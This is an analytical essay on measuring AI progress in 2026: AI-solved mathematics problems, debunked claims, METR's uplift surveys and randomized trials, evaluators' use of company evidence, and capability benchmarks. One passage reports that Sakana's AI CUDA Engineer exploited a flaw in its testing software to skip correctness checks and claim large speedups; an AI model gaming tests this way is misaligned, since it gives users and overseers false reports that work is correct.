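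OpenAI says that almost all the October results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them. The claim is believable because users describe much the same procedure. Anderson jokes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026) that you paste in an open problem, add some words of encouragement and wait an hour or two. He recommends choosing a problem that a respected mathematician thought worth writing down. So people still contributed a precise question worth answering, often decades ago.

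### Counting the solved problems

A single result may be unusual, so it is fairer to count solved problems on a list chosen without regard to whether AI solved them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent annual rate is about sixteen times the old record.

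On 20 November Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which says exactly where the important zeros of the zeta function lie. This is one of the 32 surprises that are months old, and it would have been hard to imagine even in the summer. About six weeks earlier, in October, OpenAI's result had ruled out zeros in only part of the region where they might have been. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of even that weaker result as "complete science fiction".

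The Jacobian and unit distance results are both counterexamples, but the wider record doesn't suggest that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October release had a similar share, 78 of 372.

The count has limits of its own:

- Mentions in papers measure how much attention a problem gets. AI companies also prefer famous problems, so the figure of 32% may not apply to the ordinary questions that most mathematicians work on.
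- djbinder attributes the wave to AIs and to humans with heavy AI assistance. The total therefore doesn't measure what models can do alone.
- "Resolved" can hide important details. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for instance, allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof without one in November.
- The list tells us nothing about how many attempts failed, or what they cost.

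A different ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), provides a partial check. It is based on language models' judgments of which problem in a pair is more important, and ProofAtlas warns that it is not an expert consensus. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI's October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems, or 18%. If most of the solved problems were obscure, two lists of major problems made in such different ways would probably not both include so many of them.

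Public records that include failures are still rare. Besides the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, the clearest figures come from AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for formal proofs. In May 2026 it resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%), at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

Volunteers have started to keep similar records. Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems for people's agents to attempt, and has a "graveyard" of every attempt that was handed back, with the reason. TheoremDB also keeps permanent records of attempts. These sites could eventually show which problems models keep failing on, but they also miss attempts that people abandon without reporting.

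A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the status of 111 Erdős problems on Bloom's website changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier, but nobody had reported the solutions to the site. In October 2025, outdated listings like these led to one of the best-known false alarms in AI mathematics.

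### Claims that failed a check

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. One of its videos showed Devin apparently completing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. About four weeks later Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job listing and the public code. The client had asked for instructions on running a model on a cloud server, and Devin had not provided them. Devin had also spent part of its time fixing errors in files it had created. Brown did the work in a little over half an hour, while timestamps in the video suggested Devin had taken more than six hours.

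Devin did write and run code in the demonstration, but it did not do the job named in the title. The check took weeks partly because Brown had to reconstruct the work from a video.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote code for Nvidia's graphics chips and supposedly made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Sakana published the code so other people could run it, and within about a day one user found that a program with a reported speedup of about 150 times was actually three times slower than the standard version. Sakana admitted that its system had exploited a flaw in the testing software that let some programs avoid the check for correct answers, and then revised its claims.

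In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. Weil deleted the post, and the episode was over in a day or two. Checking the claim required no new mathematics, since anyone could look at the papers' dates.

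The smaller claim was still true and useful. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that about 100 Erdős problems moved to "solved" with AI help over the following months. Most of that help was literature search, but at least two of the proofs were original. Anyone who dismissed AI mathematics because of Weil's post would have missed this early progress.

Mistakes continued in 2026, although they made up a smaller part of what companies announced. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026), citing Retraction Watch, notes that OpenAI retracted three results and revised 14 more within a day of its October release. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

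A claim from November held up less well when checked. Casey Handmer announced that he had used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers. He mentioned 50,000 audited papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) found that Claude had checked only 659 of them in detail. Durrett asked Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, to examine a few of the errors. The first was a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error.

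Torrey looked at only a few cases and had co-written a paper involved in the first one, so we can't estimate from his review how many of the 872 are false. But the original number is no longer credible without a larger check. A model can point out a supposed error in seconds, but a specialist may need much longer to decide whether it is one. The Jacobian formula, by contrast, was extremely hard to find but takes minutes to check.

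### Solving problems and understanding mathematics

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration against the way AI companies use mathematics. They accepted that models can now solve major problems in many fields, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*).

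Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because such problems usually stayed unsolved until someone had a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists worry that companies skip this process by rushing to announce results without isolating the new ideas or properly citing earlier work. They wrote that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground".

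Tao (2026) had made a related argument three days earlier. Open problems are easy to invent, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but most would teach us nothing. Fruitful ones are scarce, and he thinks AI is using them up like a nonrenewable resource. He compared this to a country surrounded by ocean running out of drinking water.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, explains why understanding matters to people outside mathematics. People who lack it often can't tell which question to ask, so they can't just request the answers they need and leave the reasons to somebody else. On this view, a library of correct but unread proofs would be worth much less than its size suggests.

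Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards for it have always changed. For example, mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in the same way. Nguyen's employer is one of the companies under criticism, but his historical point is sound. It doesn't answer the complaints about haste and credit, though, because the people who wrote that proof took decades and cited one another.

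Some AI proofs contain ideas that people can use, as well as a verdict of true or false. The technique from the unit distance proof led to a second result within a week. Roman Sauer, another contributor to the collection of reactions, recognized one of his own favourite methods in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative".

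The Jacobian formula is in between. When Alpöge posted it, it disproved the conjecture but explained almost nothing. Two days later Tao could explain most of it, though he still had no fully satisfying geometric reason for one crucial step. He used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations, so AI can also help people understand a result.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 October results could do new things with them, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave that to AI too. For now, much of the work of understanding the results falls to mathematicians who didn't ask for it. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) protests against a Caltech event where participants would prompt AI models to solve open problems.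 It complains that researchers have to verify, explain and sometimes discredit AI companies' results without pay or credit.

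## How much faster users say they work, and how much faster they do

Most users want help with ordinary work, and when they call a new model a leap, they often mean they now get more done. Researchers call this effect uplift, meaning how much more or faster a person works with an AI than without one, or than with an older one. The easiest way to measure uplift is to ask people, but their answers can be badly wrong. Much of the evidence on this comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do.

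### What workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question.

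There were three questions about value, which in outline were:

- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- If your team had to replace you with people just like you who had no AI, how many would it need to hire?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

The first and third questions should give matching answers, because someone who would have needed two months to do the work would have produced about half of it in one month. But the answers differed noticeably. Respondents probably have no precise figure in mind, so the gap between 1.4 and 2 may come largely from the wording of the questions.

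METR also asked one of the questions about other years. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. By these estimates, AI became much more useful during the year in which the November 2025 models came out. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, after a year of hearing how much AI had improved.

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, before any of the five releases that users talk about most. They reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. A year earlier they had used Claude in 28% of their work and reported a 20% gain in productivity, according to a summary titled *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*.

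The 50% gain is smaller than the threefold speedup in the later survey, but it may still be an overestimate, depending on how people understood "productivity".

### Why speed and value differ

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, all of it on her main project. She gets an AI that can't help with the project but builds charts, dashboards and small tools ten times as fast as she could. She now spends 30 hours on the project and 10 hours directing the AI, which does work that would have taken her 100 hours.

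Her week's output would have taken her 130 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say that she works more than three times as fast. But 100 of those hours are for dashboards, which she had never built before because they weren't worth her time. If an hour of dashboard work is worth a quarter of an hour on the main project, those 100 hours are worth 25. Adding the other 30 hours, she now produces the equivalent of 55 hours of main-project work instead of 40, or about 1.4 times as much.

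METR expected this kind of gap for the same reason: AI makes some less important tasks so easy that people start doing them. Its researchers suspect that Anthropic's employees may have been thinking of all the tasks they now do, including ones they would have skipped without AI, which would inflate their answers. In the August survey, such tasks made up 27% of the work Anthropic's employees did with Claude.

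AI can also increase the value of someone's work more than its speed, for instance by letting them do an important task they couldn't do before. Without AI, a website about Auden's poetry course would have taken Mollick months, which he probably could never have justified. Whether the site is valuable new work depends on how many people learn from it.

### How far to trust the answers

METR found its respondents mainly through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and people who like AI may have been more willing to complete a long survey about it. About 70% of the respondents were paid, which should have attracted some less enthusiastic people.

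Seven people gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. It also had doubts about two others, whose descriptions didn't fit what its researchers thought agents could do. One of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this person had gained speed or quantity more than value.

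METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about METR's earlier research on people's misjudgements may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them too cautious. Their work may also differ from that of the other groups. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff are more realistic, though this is also the explanation most flattering to them.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. That would be consistent with a large gain, but nobody had to pay. Even a real payment would be a poor measure of uplift, because employers receive most of the benefit when their employees get more done. A better test would compare people's answers with the time they actually took.

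### METR's 2025 trial

The clearest test of this kind is already old. From February to June 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and the researchers randomly chose whether AI could be used on each one. Most developers who used AI worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

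The experiment ruled out two sources of bias that a survey cannot. The developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so they could not save the easy ones for AI. Every developer also worked under both conditions, so differences in skill could not explain the result.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The developers had predicted AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing the tasks, they still believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

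Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it didn't help. They already knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute. The projects were large and complicated, and much of the important knowledge about them was not written down. Finally, the AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Screen recordings showed that they spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its work.

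None of this explains why the developers misjudged the result. Perhaps working with AI took less effort, and they mistook that for taking less time.

The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about Fable or Astra, which are far more capable than Sonnet 3.7. The developers' misjudgment of their speed is more relevant, because people have not changed as much as the models. The developers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the respondents in 2026 did the same, their reported threefold speedup would be twofold, and a reported 1.4-fold speedup would be a slight slowdown. There is no particular reason to expect exactly the same error from other people using better tools, but an experienced user's report of a moderate speedup doesn't by itself establish that there was any speedup.

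### The follow-up trial

In August 2025 METR (2026) started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many of them used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. As in the first trial, the developers listed tasks from their own projects, more than 800 in total, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Developers | Number | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
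|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, but their intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned readers about posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That claim uses only the better of two results and leaves out both that result's interval and METR's main message that the data were unreliable.

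The trial went wrong because it required developers to do half of their tasks without AI. More developers than before refused to take part on those terms. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

This lowers the time saving measured in the trial. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, or 30% overall. If the developer withholds half of the 40 tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving falls to 22.5%. If he withholds all 40, it falls to 10%. The measured saving also falls if the developers who gain most from AI are missing from the trial because they refuse to give it up.

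METR therefore considered its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved. It also noted that it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse. Some developers failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If those were the longest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was.

Other problems could bias the result either way. Developers who ran agents often did something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Some also said the quality of their work differed with AI, which would not show up in a comparison of times.

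The refusals show that developers expect a large gain from AI, but the 2025 developers also expected a gain and were slower. Developers may also refuse simply because they enjoy working with AI. One developer from the first trial was torn when METR invited him back, because he wanted to help but also "really like[d] using AI". After talking to its participants, METR thought it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

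### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

Both trials compared AI with no AI, so they can't show whether a new model is a leap over an older one. In November 2026 Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud tested this directly in a pilot experiment, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). They randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before Fable. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (giving an existing AI model further training) run as fast as possible.

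This design avoids the main problems of the earlier trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so people have less reason to refuse to take part. They can't hold back tasks, because there is only one. The script's running time measures their success, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how well they did.

People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people working with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so METR calculates a speedup of 1.8 times. This refers to the time needed to reach a given level of performance, not to how much faster the Fable group's final scripts ran. The first improvements in optimization are often the easiest, so four extra hours of work might bring only a little more.

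The experiment was mainly a trial of the method, and METR warns that its research notes get less review than its full research posts. There are also reasons to expect a smaller gain elsewhere:

- An agent can time a script after every change and learn at once whether the change helped. Few office tasks provide such clear feedback, and agents may be less useful when they have to guess what a customer or a manager wants.
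- The clock measured active human time. Fable may spend longer working alone or use more computing, and someone who pays for it by the token would care about that.
- Opus 4.6 was not the previous model. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 came between it and Fable 5. If the three upgrades had contributed equally, each would have made people about 1.2 times as fast.

The upgrades probably did not contribute equally. But as with Every's benchmark, someone who switched directly from the older model to Fable would have noticed a much larger change than someone who upgraded each time.

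A speedup of 1.8 times is very large by the standards of most workplace tools. It would cut eight hours of this kind of work to about four and a half. Mollick's phrase "a very real leap" fits that reasonably well. Other descriptions went further. Every called the first Fable a "warp drive", though it also found the model slow and hard to understand. Taelin put Fable's advantage on his own program at an order of magnitude. If Fable had made METR's participants ten times as fast, they would have matched the Opus group in 48 minutes.

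Taelin may still be right about his program, since a model can improve far more on one problem than on average. But the pilot shows why users' impressions are a poor guide to gains of this size. According to the medical paper that described the bead in the child's nose, other differences can easily produce a twofold effect. A user who switches to Fable may also have a better harness, an easier task or more practice with agents, and any of these could plausibly account for much of a 1.8-fold speedup. Randomly assigning the models is the simplest way to rule out these differences.

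### What happened when developers lost Fable

The suspension of Fable 5 in June allowed another comparison between models, this time on developers' everyday work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable during its first three days. Most of them switched to Opus 4.8 when Anthropic withdrew Fable for 19 days. The developers did not choose the dates, so the timing did not depend on how difficult their work was.

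Hua looked at pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that are merged into the project if accepted. Claude Code can add the model's name to a pull request, so outsiders can see which model a developer used. Fable's share of the 297 developers' pull requests fell from 82% before the suspension to under 1% during it.

To account for anything else that changed in those weeks, Hua used 8,908 developers who had stayed on Opus 4.8 as a control group. If merging had become less common for everyone in late June, for example, the drop would appear in both groups. The effect of Fable is the change in the Fable group minus the change in the control group, a method called difference-in-differences.

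The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when the developers had Fable (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied 1,208 developers who moved to a newer Claude model at one of five other releases in 2026, and their merge rate fell by 0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). In a slightly larger comparison covering six releases, developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

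The merge rate is a weak measure of productivity, so this result does not clearly contradict METR's pilot. Before Fable came out, the 297 developers already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only 7.3 percentage points. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The median time from proposing a change to merging it was under half an hour. A merge therefore shows that a developer was satisfied with the code, but not whether the code was good or how long it took to write.

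Hua anticipated some of this and checked measures with more room to improve. Only about three quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, and Fable didn't change that share either, though the interval was wide (±5.8 points). Pull requests per developer also didn't fall during the suspension. The 297 developers opened 4.8 each per day before Fable's release, 5.0 while it was unavailable and 5.2 after it returned.

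Given these figures, Fable is unlikely to have made everyday programming several times as productive. It may still have helped moderately, for example by letting users finish the same number of changes with less work or fewer bugs. The paper's title is too strong, because the upgrade data alone don't rule out an increase of up to 10% in merged changes a week.

Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that older models can already do. In Anthropic's survey of its staff, for example, more than half said they could fully hand off only 0% to 20% of their work, and they mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check and where mistakes mattered little. Hua found no sign that people gave newer models harder tasks. Hua's explanation would reconcile the two studies, because METR's participants spent a whole day on a problem they could always make more progress on.

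The developers' choices after the suspension fit this explanation. They had all tried Fable in its first three days, but once they could use it again, it was named in only 27% of their pull requests. Price, speed and usage limits may have put them off, but many evidently didn't need the stronger model for most of their work.

Hua also cites an experiment by Merali in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with different models. Each year of model progress cut the time they needed by about 8%, making them about 1.09 times as fast. That is a far smaller gain than 1.8 times in four months. Merali's experiment predates the 2026 models, so the gap may partly reflect faster progress since then, but the kind of task probably matters at least as much.

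### Why evaluators ask the staff

METR also evaluates new models before their release, mainly to judge whether AI could speed up AI research. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Testing the model alone can't answer either question, and the people who know most about the second work at Anthropic.

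The tests have also become less informative. In June METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but METR did not have enough hard tasks to establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

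Although the June results were strong, METR judged them consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", and said that a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this. METR published its assessment on the day Fable came out, when many users were calling the model a leap. Both can be right, because a fast trend may predict a large step. METR had also seen weaknesses that users could easily miss in a brief demonstration. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

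By September, Anthropic's own information had become METR's main evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member who tracks AI's effect on research, and what METR already knew about earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement.

METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results are easy to check. It based this mainly on a strong result on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on what Anthropic had said in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

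These two kinds of evidence partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The speedrun covers only one task, but its result is a measured time, not Anthropic's opinion. Anthropic's researchers have used the model on a much wider range of work, but they are judging their employer's product and may misjudge their own speed, as the developers did in 2025. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought this unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication, although METR approved the final text and was not paid for the work.

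### How METR weighed what Anthropic's staff said

METR has been much more critical of staff surveys used as evidence on their own. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The argument relied partly on an internal survey of how employees used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing could affect the answers. METR also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

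It also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one person's missing answer as a "no". According to METR, the surveys in Anthropic's published documentation for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. In a group that small, one answer is more than 5% of the total. Even if all 19 of 19 respondents say no, about 15% of the wider staff could still think the answer is yes.

Outsiders would have had trouble finding these problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey. METR had asked the company more than two dozen questions.

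METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

To get better testimony, METR has suggested that companies survey more people, offer finer-grained answer choices and ask about value instead of speed. It also recommends asking managers, or employees who study productivity, because they can compare many people's work and may be less biased than someone describing their own.

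METR's *Notes* describe another approach, in which Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to estimate an upper bound on how much agents increase the staff's productivity. Transcripts don't depend on memory, but they cover only the tasks people chose to give an agent, which are likely to be the ones where it helps most.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies an uplift of more than 2x for individual researchers.

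In a simple economic model called Cobb–Douglas, an eightfold rise in code could mean a much smaller rise in research output. The model assumes that people keep spending the same share of their time on coding, and total output is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of that share. If coding was a third of the work, output would double, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If it was a fifth, output would grow to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

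The main doubt is how much the extra code is worth. A commenter on Kwa's LessWrong post wrote that AI lets their team test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. This is the dashboard problem at the scale of a company. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other human did.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR later got much closer access to Anthropic. METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help competitors move faster. METR was allowed to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published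 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

That is much more useful than an anonymous employee's enthusiasm because readers know what kind of evidence is missing, though they can't examine most of it themselves. METR had closer access, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

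## Benchmarks, capability indices and time horizons

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and marks them by the same rules, so it doesn't rely on a company's staff to estimate how much faster they work with a model. But a benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score near zero because it is too hard for them, or near 100% because it is too easy. Researchers get around this by combining many benchmarks into one capability index or by rating tasks on how long they take people.

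### How a capability index works

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Anson Ho and colleagues introduced in 2025. It works like the statistics that let examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, because the scores of other models tested on both can link the benchmarks.

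The formula depends only on the gap between C and D, so the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Those models came out almost fourteen months apart, so one point equaled about three weeks of progress at that period's pace. Because the scale is arbitrary, a model with 160 points can't be called 7% more capable than one with 150.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1. If a model scores 50%, five more points of ability raise its score to 62%. If it scores 98%, the same gain in ability adds less than one percentage point.

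### Fable 5's lead in points and in users' opinion

Fable 5 scored 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one or two points above GPT-5.5 Pro. At a rate of one point every three weeks, that lead equals three to six weeks of progress, yet some users called it the largest gap since GPT-4.

Part of the explanation is that many users were comparing Fable with Opus 4.8, not with GPT-5.5 Pro. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the Mythos models follow a higher line than the Opus and Sonnet models. The gain over Opus varied greatly between tests, as these figures from Anthropic show.

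| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| RiemannBench (research mathematics) | 34% | 55% |
| BenchCAD (computer-aided design) | 27.3% | 38.4% |
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical olympiad) | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| FinanceAgent | 54% | 56.3% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 15.5% | 17.4% |

Someone doing research mathematics could reasonably report a leap, and someone automating office paperwork could reasonably report almost nothing.

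But Fable also beat every rival, not only Opus, by a wide margin on at least one test. In FrogsGame, a model has to train a weaker model to solve a puzzle. Fable worked for 17 hours without human help and averaged 34%, while every other frontier model averaged under 4%. One result like this hardly moves an index that combines many benchmarks, but a user whose work resembles that task would notice the difference.

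The index also relies heavily on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as Mowshowitz pointed out. OpenAI's models had long led on FrontierMath, and most of Fable's admirers used Fable for other things. The emphasis on mathematics was still not much of a handicap, because Fable scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the fourth and hardest. Epoch AI later rated Fable 5.1 three points higher for software than overall. If the same was true of Fable 5, programmers saw a somewhat larger lead than the headline score suggests, but not one comparable to GPT-4's.

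Fable's score was also uncertain. Epoch AI had not finished testing Fable when the model was suspended, and Epoch published 90% intervals that Mowshowitz thought "far too broad". The real lead could have been several points or none. This uncertainty makes the users' verdict harder to refute but does not support it.

Saturation probably hid some of the gain, because a large difference in ability produces only a tiny difference in scores when a benchmark is near its ceiling. Anthropic regards GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions on which Fable scored 94%, as saturated, and the olympiad had almost no marks left to win. However, saturation would also hide GPT-5.5 Pro's strengths.

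The later release of Fable 5.1 gives another reason to doubt that the leaps users report follow the index. By September it had reached 164, three points above Fable 5. That gap is larger than Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro, yet Fable 5.1 is not among the releases that users most often call leaps. The most likely explanation for the reaction to Fable 5 in June is that users were coming from Opus and that Fable 5's advantage was concentrated in long, difficult jobs, as Anthropic said. An average over many tests, some of them short, would understate that kind of improvement.

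### What one number hides

GPT-6 Astra took first place on the ECI in September. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits the score by subject:

| | Overall | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | – |

Astra has a higher overall score than Fable 5.1 but scores three points lower in software, so a programmer who compared only the overall scores would choose the model with the lower software score. Astra's score of 170 in mathematics was a record.

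Results can also be uneven within one kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, found Astra about 90 Elo points above GPT-5.6 Sol on long office assignments, which means Astra would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Astra's analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse, so a manager who wanted finished slides might have preferred Sol, the older model.

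The ranking depends on which fields the testers include. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. It left out fields such as government and real estate because it expects frontier models to matter less there. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. The overall result is more reliable than the results for individual fields, which have fewer than 19 tasks on average, so one extra success can raise a model's score in a field by about five points.

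A benchmark score can depend more on the harness than on the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, scored the same model at 63%, and at 99% with "a new provider adapter harness". That 36-point gap is larger than any difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable in the table above.

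### Saturated and contaminated tests

OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. The next model can gain at most two percentage points on the first test and none on the second, however much better it is.

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of programming ability, had other problems besides saturation. It consists of 500 real problems from Python projects on GitHub. The model gets the code as it was before someone fixed the problem and has to change it so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI published this version in 2024, after programmers had screened an older benchmark for faulty problems. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other companies to do the same.

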